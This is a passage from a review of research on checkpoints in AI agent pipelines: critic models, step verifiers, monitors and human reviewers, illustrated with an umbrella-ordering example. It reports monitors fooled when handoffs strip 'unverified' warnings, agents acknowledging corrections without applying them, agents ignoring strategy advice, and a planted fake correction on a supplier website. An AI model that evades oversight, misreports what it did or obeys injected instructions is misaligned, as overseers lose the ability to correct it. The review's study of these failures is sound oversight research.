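The measured figure was 16.2 percent. The paper attributes the gap to numbers that the gates missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted them. A more basic problem is that the formula needs the share of errors reaching each gate that get past it, but the measured rates seem to be shares of all 346 errors. If the second gate had caught 51.7 percent of what the first one missed, the two together would have caught 88 percent, not 76.9 percent.

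This matters for the paper's advice to leave out the third gate, which caught only 10.7 percent of the errors. Only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text by then, so the gate caught over 40 percent of those. The first gate flagged three quarters of the errors, but 70 percent still appeared in the analyst's output, compared with 92 percent without gates. Most of the improvement came later, and nobody tested the first gate on its own.

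### A critic that can send the work back

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking a coding agent's work, including an end check that could return work. The study used seven models and about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from software projects.

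Four of the designs use a critic, a separate and usually cheaper language model, for a final review after the agent declares the task finished and before the system accepts the work. The critic reads the task and the agent's changes, runs its own tests and reports what it finds, but may not alter the work. If it objects, the agent revises the work, and the system accepts the next version without another review.

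| Form of checking | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Cost (no check = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start to test the work | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Agent rechecks its own work at the end | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 if the system rejects the first version |
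| Separate critic at the end | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

The gains are percentage points of tasks solved, averaged over the models. The best critic design raised the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved from 55.1 to 64.6 percent. The costs include the critic and the revision. Zhang and colleagues picked tasks partly because they left room for improvement, so the gains might be smaller on an ordinary workload.

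The study also included 18 visual tasks, such as building a game. Human raters compared the finished products without knowing which had been through a check, and the critic designs won by a net 13.2 to 23.8 points. The raters had no part in the pipeline.

Here a late check did better than reminders along the way. But this comparison also changes both the timing and the checker, because the reminders ask the agent to check itself and the critic is a different model. Comparing self-checks with critics when both run at the end is more informative. On Terminal-Bench, the best critic gained 9.5 points and the best self-check gained 6.0, while on SWE-bench Verified they were nearly equal. The critic cost less on both.

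A late check probably works better for software than for the financial reports because a finished program can still be run. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for dates in log files, and the pattern passed the agent's own tests. The critic then tried a line where the date came before the network address. The pattern missed it, and the agent fixed the pattern. A reader of the Boeing report can't run a comparable test without the filing.

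In one case of late review, the critic correctly found that cancelled jobs did not clean up after themselves, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent had finished the repair.

In one critic design, more review helped a little. The agent solved 62.7 percent of Terminal-Bench tasks at $0.47 per attempt with a single round of review, and 66.1 percent at $0.77 with up to four rounds. With four critics reviewing the same version, it did almost as well, solving 65.8 percent, and the cost was only $0.62 because it revised its work just once. A company with a buyer and an accountant who both comment on orders could similarly save work by collecting their objections before the agent starts again.

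### What disappears at the handoffs

A final reviewer depends on what earlier steps pass on. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested what happens when one small model summarises a note marked as unverified and another compresses it for storage. The models often dropped the mark and kept only the claim that someone had authorised the action.

Automated monitors approved almost no risky requests when the mark was intact, but they also turned down many safe ones. After the two handoffs, they turned down no safe requests, and their approval of risky ones rose to between 0.57 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger summarising model usually kept the warning but moved it to the end, and approval of risky requests stayed high. In the umbrella pipeline, "900, but one customer bought most of last week's stock" could similarly become "forecast: 900" by the time the order is ready.

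### Checking only some of the steps

Checking every step avoids such losses, but it is expensive and may not improve the result much. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At each checked step, the agent proposes three possible actions and a verifier picks one.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost (no check = 1) |
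|---|---|---|
| No check | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Pick the best of three finished runs | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Check every step with the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Check every step with a small model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Check 3.4% of steps with a small trained model | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The margins of error are about a percentage point either way, so the table doesn't establish which arrangement solves the most tasks. The differences in cost are much clearer, although the figures leave out the cost of running the small model. With a second agent, picking from finished runs and selective checking both solved 74.3 percent of tasks, but picking from finished runs cost 4.19 times as much as no check, while selective checking cost 1.13 times as much.

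The selective version scores each proposed action and asks for alternatives only if the score is low. In an earlier test, Zou and colleagues checked only the steps in which the agent was wrapping up its work, about 4 percent of the total. The agent solved 76.6 percent of tasks at 1.29 times the original cost, compared with 76.0 percent at 2.32 times the original cost when they checked every step. Checks at fixed intervals didn't bring the same benefit. Even spacing makes sense for a chain of similar calculations, but in real tasks some steps matter far more than others.

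In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) looked for those steps by inserting faults into more than 100 workflows and measuring how much the final accuracy fell. They replaced instructions, removed earlier messages or replaced a step's output. Faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could repair them. Faults in the first steps did the second most, because an instruction misread there can affect everything that follows. Faults in the middle did the least, except where a step combined several inputs.

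Sherlock therefore places its checks on the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. For the same budget, this gave higher accuracy than placing checks randomly or evenly. This order is nearly the opposite of Singh and Pawar's advice to start with the first handoff. The two studies are compatible because Singh and Pawar inserted no errors late in the pipeline, and their later agents had no filings they could use to correct early errors.

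Depending on the method, a single check can make a step take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much. Sherlock uses a trained model to choose a suitable checking method for each step. Ro and colleagues report that it raised accuracy by 18.3 percent on average compared with no checks, and that its checking costs were 26 percent lower than those of a competing system that searches for good workflows. Their main agent used a small model from 2024, which leaves more errors to catch than a current model would.

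To save time, Sherlock starts the next steps while a check is still running, and discards their results if the check changes the output they used. If checks leave a share *m* of outputs unchanged, the expected waste is

(1 − *m*) × (cost of the steps run ahead).

On three sets of tasks, working ahead instead of waiting for each check cut the average time to a fully checked result by 22 to 49 percent. Several methods left 60 to 80 percent of outputs unchanged, but on tasks that involved tools, some left only 10 to 13 percent unchanged, in which case nearly all the work done ahead would be wasted.

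The same trick could work with a slow human reviewer. Suppose a manager accepts 90 percent of forecasts unchanged, and choosing a supplier and drafting the order costs 50p in computing. Doing that work before she answers wastes 5p per order on average, and the draft is ready as soon as she accepts a forecast. The pipeline still has to wait for her answer before placing the order.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

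In the previous section's cost model, a false alarm was a nuisance that someone had to sort out. If the reviewer's objection takes effect, a false alarm can also turn good work into bad.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. Given one failing and one successful run, the critic would rate the failing one riskier about 94 percent of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning. On questions that required several sources, these interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64 percent to 38.5 percent or less. On simulated household tasks, where agents nearly always failed anyway, they raised the success rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

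If a share *p* of runs would fail without help, the change in the success rate is

*p* × (share of failing runs rescued) − (1 − *p*) × (share of good runs ruined).

In a pilot with 50 household tasks, the interventions rescued about 12 percent of the runs that would have failed and ruined about 56 percent of those that would have succeeded. At those rates, interrupting helps only if more than 82 percent of runs would otherwise fail. In the pilot 89 percent would have, so interrupting helped. With an agent that usually succeeds, it would have ruined far more runs than it rescued.

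Vasudev and colleagues suggest choosing among finished runs when interruptions do more harm than good. Choosing at the end can't derail a run, but in Zou and colleagues' tests it cost more than three times as much as a single run and gained 0.4 points with one agent and 1.7 with the other. The critic warned the agent that failure was likely but didn't identify the mistake, whereas a manager who changes 900 to 300 gives the agent a specific correction.

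A reviewer with the power to replace a decision can do even more damage. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) had two models review choices among seven policies. A choice was correct if it had the lowest total loss for everyone among the policies that kept one protected party's loss within a limit. Ali gave each model 96 choices that were already correct, and each model replaced 85 of them with worse ones.

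Ali then applied a narrower rule to the same reviews. A replacement counted only if the reviewer documented that the original choice broke the limit and the new one did not, and a program confirmed both claims against the data. This evidence gate preserved all 96 correct choices and every successful repair of a choice that broke the limit. But it also blocks every improvement to a choice that is within the limit but not optimal. In another set of tasks, about selecting public projects, this lowered the share of such choices that ended up optimal by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other.

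Giving the reviewer more options did not reliably replace the gate. When Ali let the models retain, replace or escalate a choice, one retained all 48 correct choices but also 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. The other replaced all 48 correct choices. Neither escalated any. Both models are small and the tasks were neat tables of numbers, so the rates won't apply elsewhere. Still, a company can't assume that a reviewer will escalate cases just because the option exists.

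### What carries over to people

The detection rates and cost ratios don't apply to human checkpoints. The programs compared numbers with known answers or ran code, so studies with people are needed to measure how many errors people catch. A critic model added at most 25 percent to the cost of a run, but ten minutes of a manager's time could cost more than the whole run.

The loss of information should carry over, because it happens before anyone starts reviewing. However careful the manager is, she can't see from a finished order for 900 umbrellas that one festival organiser caused the jump. If she reviews only the finished order, the pipeline should attach the original sales figures and any warnings, and let her send the order back to the forecasting step. A single late checkpoint might be enough if the pipeline does both; otherwise, it makes more sense for her to check the forecast.

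An evidence gate is harder to apply to her. It would work for a rule such as a spending limit, where a program can verify her objection. But the festival isn't in the system's data, so a gate that accepted only documented violations would block the correction she is there to make. Ali suggests, but hasn't tested, letting reviewers act alone on verifiable violations and sending other changes to a second person or a vote. This extra step is reasonable for large loans but would take too long for decisions about umbrellas.

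A store could easily adapt the pilot for a human reviewer. It would run 50 past orders with and without the manager's corrections, compare both versions with what customers later bought, and count the bad orders she fixed and the good ones she ruined. She would have to make her corrections without knowing the later sales. If bad orders are rare, 50 orders may include too few of them to show whether she helps.

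## Can AI agents be redirected? Tests with simulated and scripted guidance

A mid-run correction helps only if the agent follows it and revises its earlier work to match. Researchers have tested whether agents can do this by giving them guidance from a script or from a language model that plays the user.

### A simulated user for a web agent

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI, the web agent with editable plans, on 162 tasks from GAIA. Each GAIA question has one short correct answer, but finding it takes research, calculation or work with files. One question asks for the check digit that a botanical database's ID number for a group of fungi would have if it were an ISBN.

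A language model without tools played the user. In one version, this was o4-mini, which does better on many tasks than GPT-4o, the model behind the agents. In the other, it was GPT-4o with a human-written plan for solving the task. Both simulated users commented on the agent's plan before the run and answered when the agent asked for help. If the agent finished without an answer, the simulated user gave one.

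| | No user | Stronger model as user | Same model with a written plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 30.3% | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Tasks in which the agent asked for help | – | 4.3% | 10% |
| Requests in each of those tasks | – | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The tests ran in April and May 2025. A current model would probably solve more of the tasks alone, which would leave less for a user to add.

Some of the gain comes from the user giving answers rather than steering the agent. With the written plan, the agent and user together completed about 35 more tasks than the agent alone, but the user supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks, or about 29. The written plans often contained the correct answer. Mozannar and colleagues tuned the user's instructions to keep it from giving the answer away, but it still did so in 6 percent of the tasks in which the agent gave a final answer, or about eight.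 They don't report how many of these 37 tasks the agent would have solved anyway. If it would have solved almost none of them, supplied and leaked answers could account for the whole gain.

Requests for help during the run can explain only part of the gain with the stronger model. The agent asked for help in about seven tasks but completed about 20 more tasks than it did alone. The rest of the gain must have come from comments on the plan, answers the user supplied, or chance. A cleaner test would let the user comment but not supply answers, and would count a missing answer as a failure.

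### Changing a request halfway through

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built InterruptBench, a test of how web agents handle a change to a request they are already working on. It uses 165 tasks on copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as an incomplete or mistaken request and a later message that puts it right, and Zou and colleagues checked the results by hand. There are three kinds of change:

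| Change | What the later message does | Example for a stock order |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Supplies a missing detail | "Order umbrellas", then "they have to arrive by Friday" |
| Revision | Corrects a mistake | "Order 900", then "sorry, I meant 300" |
| Retraction | Drops a requirement | "Order umbrellas with wooden handles", then "any handle will do" |

To decide when to interrupt, they first let the agent work on the initial request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed the run and inserted the message after 60 percent of those actions. The table shows how often each model fulfilled the final request. The figures in brackets are for runs without the message.

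| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

(These percentages follow from the paper's counts of successful and failed runs. Two of its captions swap the labels for success and failure, but the main text makes clear which is which.)

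All six models used the messages. The benefit was clearest after a revision, when the models almost never succeeded without a message. Even so, the best model failed nearly half the time. Zou and colleagues conclude that handling interruptions "remains a persistent bottleneck". That may be true, but the models never received the complete request at the start of a run, so the results don't show whether they struggled with the interruption or with the websites.

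Another version of the test split the missing information across three messages of different kinds. Once all three had arrived, Opus completed 42 percent of the tasks, about 10 percentage points fewer than with a single message. Sonnet and Haiku did about as well with three messages as with one, so splitting a correction into several messages does not always make it harder to follow.

Following a correction took few extra actions, with most successful runs finishing within about ten actions of the message. An addition changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model, but Haiku wrote 44 percent more text, Sonnet 22 percent more and Opus 8 percent more. For all three, the increase was larger in runs that failed both with and without the message than in runs that succeeded both ways. Retractions shortened the average run by 2 to 8 actions, probably because the agent could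 stop looking for something that didn't exist.

One task shows how an agent can acknowledge a correction without following it. A user asks how long it takes to walk to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh compared with driving. The agent opens the directions page, enters the city centre as the starting point and clicks "Go". The user then adds that the trip should start from Randyland, an art museum. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the form and reports the times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it changes the starting point, recalculates both routes and reports the difference.

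An agent ordering umbrellas could make the same mistake by replying "Understood, 300" but leaving 900 in the order form. After a correction, the runtime should therefore show the manager the current order form as well as the agent's reply.

A correction replaces part of the task, but sometimes a user only wants the agent to do something else first. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) tests this with agents that navigate a physical space. The agents carry out an inserted task and then have to finish the original one from wherever they end up.

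### Interrupting a model while it reasons

A message can also arrive before the agent acts, while a reasoning model is still writing out the long chain of thought that comes before its answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, gave models mathematics and programming problems, cut off their chains of thought at points between 10 and 90 percent of full length, inserted an instruction and let the models continue. They mainly used small open models, such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, because commercial services don't let outsiders edit a chain of thought in progress.

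| Interruption | Typical failure | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| An order to answer now | Reasoning leakage | Continues its reasoning inside the answer, which can become ten times as long; in programs, it reasons in the comments |
| A request to hurry | Panic | Ends its reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer |
| A correction to the problem | Self-doubt | Questions whether the correction is right and carries on with the original problem |

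Panic occurred mostly on hard problems, where requests to hurry lowered accuracy by up to 30 percent. A manager who tells an agent to hurry because a supplier closes at five may therefore get a quicker but worse order.

Corrections did more damage, lowering accuracy by up to 60 percent when they came late. Unlike InterruptBench, this test included runs in which the model had the correct problem from the start, which gives a baseline for measuring the effect of a late correction. When corrections arrived 30 percent of the way through, self-doubt accounted for about 80 percent of the resulting errors. In one programming problem, a jury awarded scores from 0 to *y*, and the user later corrected the minimum to 1. The model's reasoning included the correction but kept returning to the original wording, even though the model had instructions to expect updates.

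Wu and colleagues found a simple partial remedy, which was to follow the correction with a sentence, written in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on competition problems and programming tasks. With the added sentence, continuing also usually took less reasoning than starting again. On programming tasks, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110 percent of its original amount of reasoning.

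However, a model that accepts every update is easier to trick. The runtime can identify which messages come from the user, so it should add the sentence only to those, and not to a "correction" that the agent finds on a supplier's website.

### Changing an agent's strategy

In these tests the corrections were facts, such as a starting point or a minimum score. It can be harder to get an agent to drop an approach that isn't working. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents given ten hours to train a language model for a particular test. In 1,338 recorded runs, they identified 3,557 pairs of successive training rounds. The agents changed strategy between rounds in only 74 of these pairs, or 2.1 percent.

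Advice from another AI system didn't change this. In one run on each of three tests, an evaluator agent examined the results and made suggestions. The main agent adopted all 22 suggestions about details such as settings and output format, but none of the 21 about strategy, many of which were the same suggestion repeated. On a programming test, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The main agent wrote the code for it but never ran that code.

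Lim and colleagues then had a person intervene, either before training or partway through. For the review before training, they used AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems. The agent first proposed training the model mainly on example answers. The reviewer asked it to keep this to a short warm-up and spend most of the time on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The agent agreed, and dropped the warm-up when it found it was unnecessary.

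So the agent could carry out a strategy it hadn't chosen, but it then stuck to that strategy as firmly as it had to its own in other runs. It reached its best score within the first few rounds, and most later rounds scored zero. It adjusted the settings back and forth without restoring its best version or reconsidering the approach.

To test intervention partway through a run, Lim and colleagues took one completed run on each of three tests, went back to a saved state and gave the agent a different instruction. In one version they told it to switch to a named strategy built around reinforcement learning. In another they only asked it to reconsider its strategy. Each version had as much time left as the original run had at that point.

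| | Original run | Asked to reconsider | Told to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

When asked to reconsider, the agent decided to keep its strategy in all three cases. The warnings from Vasudev and colleagues' critic were as unspecific as this request. A manager who thinks an agent is approaching the wrong suppliers should probably tell it which ones to try instead.

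The improvement from switching is less impressive than it looks. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and two solved problems out of 30 could easily be luck. More importantly, the chosen runs seem to have been poor ones, since three other runs with the same set-up and no human guidance averaged 77.3 percent on GSM8K and 62.8 percent on HumanEval. The instruction therefore improved runs that were going badly, but it didn't raise the agent's scores above what it often achieved by itself.

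Lim and colleagues also chose the moment and the new strategy after seeing how each run ended. A supervisor watching a live run doesn't know whether the next round will improve the score. When agents in the recorded runs changed their training method, scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

### A monitor that can reopen a finished run

Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, describe a monitor program that decides when a research agent needs guidance. The agent's task was to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The monitor starts the agent and waits until an evaluation has finished and the result files are complete. It then sends a summary to a judge, a separate language model, and uses the judge's advice to decide whether to stay silent, send a correction or reopen a run that the agent considers finished.

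In the clearest example, the agent had produced two versions of the model:

| Version | Overall score | Change in the score for boreal forests |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The aggressive version had a slightly higher overall score, but the difference was too small to mean anything. It improved predictions for regions with few fires but made them much worse for northern forests, where fires are common. The judge rejected it for that reason, and the run accepted the gentler version. A retailer could face the same choice if a new forecasting method did slightly better on average across 100 stores but left the five coastal stores short of umbrellas.

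The original instructions already required the agent to check each region. Adding a paragraph that encouraged it to look for mechanisms from other fields changed where it started but not how good its results were. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that a prompt can't replace the monitor because it can't act once the agent has stopped. They are right about prompts, but a final review could also act at that point if the reviewer can send work back, like the critics for coding agents in the previous section.

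In two other runs, the monitor made the agent continue when it tried to stop. One of these runs still ended with the original fire model, so the extra search didn't improve it. Srinivasan and Paragiri base their main claim on a single run that finished cleanly, and they haven't measured how often the monitor changes a result. The agent and the judge both used GPT-5.5, so the judge didn't need a stronger model to reject the agent's preferred version.

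### Early and late guidance

The best time to intervene depends on what the person knows. Someone who already knows a relevant fact, such as the delivery deadline, gains nothing by waiting to share it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the models made more mistakes when a correction came late.

For web agents, the effect of timing is less clear. Zou and colleagues repeated their test, sending the message at four different points. Opus completed 47 percent of tasks when the message came after 20 percent of the original actions, and 57 percent when it came after 80 percent. Sonnet's success fell from 47 to 42 percent. They conclude that larger models cope well with late changes but smaller ones don't.

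The evidence for the smaller models is unreliable, however, because some rows in the table of results by timing look like copying errors. Haiku and DeepSeek have identical figures for every website at three of the four points, and Mistral and Qwen have identical figures at the last one. Haiku's success rate at the 60 percent point is 28 percent in that table, but 37 to 38 percent in the main results.

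Other guidance depends on results that don't exist when the run begins. A reviewer reading a training plan can't know that the third round will bring no improvement. In the GSM8K run, Lim and colleagues' instruction to switch came after the first of six training rounds. By then the model had learned to format its answers correctly, which probably made the new strategy easier to start, and the agent still had time to carry it out. This test also had the largest gain. It is only one run, but a planned checkpoint after the first real result seems more promising than a review of the plan alone.

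For long tasks, Lim and colleagues suggest making "continue or switch" an explicit decision after every evaluation, though they haven't tested this. For example, a manager ordering umbrellas could give the agent a deadline and budget at the start, then check in when the first quotes arrive. If every supplier wants double the usual price, she can tell the agent to order raincoats instead, before it spends an hour negotiating.

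The fire model shows that guidance at the very end can work too, as long as nothing has taken effect.

### What simulated users leave out

Mozannar and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time, not only when the agent asks. But their simulated user was always available, and one version had a correct plan for every task. A manager with forty other orders may answer after an hour, skim the plan or know no more about the suppliers than the agent does, so she could help the agent less than the simulated user did.

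Every message in InterruptBench is correct, necessary and sent at a time the experimenters chose. Wu and colleagues also sent only one useful update per problem, and they list unclear, hostile and repeated interruptions as subjects for later work. None of these studies measured how often an agent follows a wrong correction. That matters because making an agent less likely to follow wrong corrections can make it more likely to ignore right ones. An agent that accepts every message will order 30 umbrellas when the manager leaves off a zero, but one that questions unlikely messages may ignore the correction that would have saved the order.

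The scripted tests also don't measure whether a user would notice a problem. After a mistaken request, Opus completed 54 percent of InterruptBench's tasks if it received a correction and 2 percent if it didn't. If a real user noticed only half of her mistakes in time, and the tasks where she did were no easier or harder than the rest, the agent would complete about 28 percent.

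## Studies of people at checkpoints

The simulated users in the tests above always answered, never got tired and had nothing else to do. Studies with people can show whether a real reviewer notices a mistake, whether her correction improves the result, and how much time and effort this takes her. Many also measure how much control participants felt they had, which is a poor guide to how well they did. Most of the participants below were crowd workers, students or researchers, and their mistakes had no real consequences, so a trained buyer who is accountable for her orders may behave differently.

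### Editing the plan, checking the actions, or both

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people work online with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks. The assistant, which used GPT-3.5, first wrote a plan and then turned each main step of the plan into one action in a simulated environment. Each participant worked in one of four conditions:

- **Neither.** The assistant planned and acted alone, and the participant accepted what it did.
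- **Actions.** The participant saw each action before it ran and could approve it, comment on it or replace it.
- **Plan.** The participant could add, delete, split or rewrite steps before the assistant started, and then had no further say.
- **Both.** The participant edited the plan and then checked each action.

The table shows how often the final result was correct.

| Task | Neither | Actions | Plan | Both |
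|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

On average, taking part made little difference. Participants who did both did two percentage points better than those who did neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also took longer, and He and colleagues paid them for 10 minutes more than the estimated 30.

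Individual tasks show much more. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions into one step, but each step became a single action, so the assistant carried out only one of them. Participants who checked actions saw only those the assistant proposed and could not add the missing one. Participants who edited the plan could have split the step, and the tutorial had explained why they might need to, but few of them ended up with both transactions. An action gate on umbrella orders would likewise miss a delivery that the pipeline failed to book.

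The plan for the alarms was perfect from the start, so editing could only make it worse. Success fell from 95 percent to 75 percent when participants edited the plan and the assistant then acted alone. The harm from these human edits resembles that from Vasudev and colleagues' critic, which also ruined good runs.

The plan for the trip to Japan was also correct, but the assistant then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent this mistake because it happened later. Checking the assistant's actions raised success from 6 to 23 percent, but most participants who did so still ended up with the wrong trip.

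Most of these participants did more than click "approve". Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could check actions, 114 stepped in at least once. But many of their changes were unnecessary or wrong. Editing improved the currency plan but harmed all three plans that had been perfect, so the average quality of the plans fell slightly.

Participants who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who checked actions reported more effort. People who did neither were the most confident in the plan and its execution. Participants who did either task did not report understanding the assistant significantly better, though their actual understanding was not tested.

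GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would make fewer mistakes, but they would not necessarily be easier to spot. The stakes were also very low, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. The analysis left out four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans, so it may understate how much harm editing can do.

### Trust in plausible plans

People who accept wrong advice because it comes from a machine show what psychologists call automation bias. To look for misplaced trust, He and colleagues asked participants before each run whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Their scores make it possible to work out how many people in the "neither" group said yes:

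| Task | Quality of the plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86 percent of participants trusted the flawed plans and 87 percent trusted the good ones, so a plan's quality had almost no effect on their trust. The researchers suspect that the flawed plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant said they mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

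This is strong evidence that people couldn't tell good plans from bad ones, but weaker evidence of automation bias. Trusting the credit card plan was reasonable, since it worked 78 percent of the time, yet the study counts this trust as a mistake. The flaw in the currency plan came from a software rule, not a misunderstanding about money. No group worked without the assistant, so we don't know how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

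The same participants did better after seeing the result. In the currency task, 11 percent of the "neither" group distrusted the plan, but after the assistant carried it out, 48 percent distrusted the outcome. About half still trusted the outcome even though a transaction was missing. Approving each action didn't help people judge the outcome, as 44 percent of that group distrusted it. For this kind of mistake, a final review before the result takes effect might catch more than plan approval.

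Participants with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the result was correct, and so were those who generally tend to trust machines. Both correlations were weak, at about −0.2.

### Better tools for editing a plan

Better tools might help people repair plans more successfully. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with AMBIPOM, a prototype that shows a plan as a diagram of linked steps. (The two first authors named He are different people.) Thirteen people from an industrial research lab each answered eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born. Each question came with a plan that could contain errors, and participants had to repair it and find the answer.

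For half of the questions, participants used a basic version that let them comment on the whole plan in writing or edit single steps and links by hand. The advanced version also let them comment on a selected part of the plan, and merge or split steps, with a language model's help if they wanted it.

| | Basic version | Advanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Completeness of the plan (0 to 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
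| Time per question | 8.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Editing operations | 30 | 45 |
| Mental effort of editing the diagram (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The two versions differed by four correct answers out of 52 attempts each, which may be due to chance. There is no sign that the extra tools improved the answers or saved time, but they did make editing feel easier. A company that only asked its staff which version they liked could easily buy the wrong one.

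Part of the reason may be that when someone comments on a selected part of the plan, the model receives only that part. This prevents it from disturbing the rest of the plan, but also from taking the rest into account. In automated tests on mathematics problems, repaired plans led to the right answer 84 percent of the time when the model received the whole plan, and 55 percent when it received only the selected part. If our manager asked for a new umbrella supplier by selecting only the supplier step, the delivery step might still assume the old supplier's schedule.

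The participants understood these trade-offs fairly well. One compared commenting on the whole plan to "rolling a dice", because the model might rewrite parts that were fine. Editing by hand was predictable but tedious. Nobody named it as their favourite method, but participants kept using it for small repairs. In the basic version, they rated it closer to what they intended than written comments (6.4 versus 5.6 out of 7).

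Participants also checked less as a session went on. Early on, they recalculated numbers and inspected intermediate results, but later they often accepted answers that merely looked plausible. The researchers observed this but didn't count it, so we don't know how many errors went unnoticed as a result. Checking declined even though participants knew the weaknesses of language models and said they usually verified the output. He and colleagues call the decline a paradox because they report that trust in the tools rose over the same period. That rise is doubtful, though, because they compare an earlier rating of language models in general with a later rating of the merge and split tools.

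Since everyone could edit the plans, the study can't show whether editing is better than leaving a plan alone.

### Accepting, repairing or trying again

In *OmniScribble*, Trinh, To and Le (2026) studied checkpoints in a creative task, where a reviewer's taste largely decides what counts as an error. OmniScribble turns a drawing into an animation. The AI first proposes which lines belong to which object, such as a bird or a branch, and then how each object should move. The system pauses after each proposal so the user can accept it, correct it by hand or ask for a new one.

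Eight people aged 20 to 25 each animated two drawings with the AI and two by hand. The median time fell from 233 seconds by hand to 72 seconds with the AI, not counting rendering time. Participants immediately accepted the AI's proposal at 27 of the 32 checkpoints. They accepted 15 of the 16 groupings of lines but only 12 of the 16 movements.

In the other five cases, two participants corrected the proposal by hand, one asked for a new version twice, and two asked for a new version and then corrected that. They tended to fix small errors, such as a stray line, themselves so that the AI couldn't spoil the parts that were right. For larger problems, such as a bird flying the wrong way, it was easier to describe the mistake and let the AI try again. A screen with only "yes" and "no" would have been awkward in all five cases.

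Proposed movements took a median of 37 seconds when participants accepted them at once and 93 seconds when participants corrected them. Specifying movements entirely by hand took a median of 158 seconds, so even the corrected proposals seem to have saved time, though there were only four.

Participants felt slightly more in control with the AI than without it (median ratings of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 7). This is surprising because the AI made most of the decisions, and it may mean that being able to correct a proposal is enough to make people feel in control. But Trinh and colleagues compared working by hand with using AI plus checkpoints, and had no group that used the AI without checkpoints. The time saved therefore comes from the AI, and the study can't show whether the checkpoints improved the animations.

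The 27 proposals accepted out of 32 were not necessarily good. Some participants said they let small flaws pass because correcting them wasn't worth the effort, which is more reasonable for a drawing of a cartoon bird than for a payment. Approval rates in daily use are just as ambiguous as a measure of quality.

### Predicting when people want to step in

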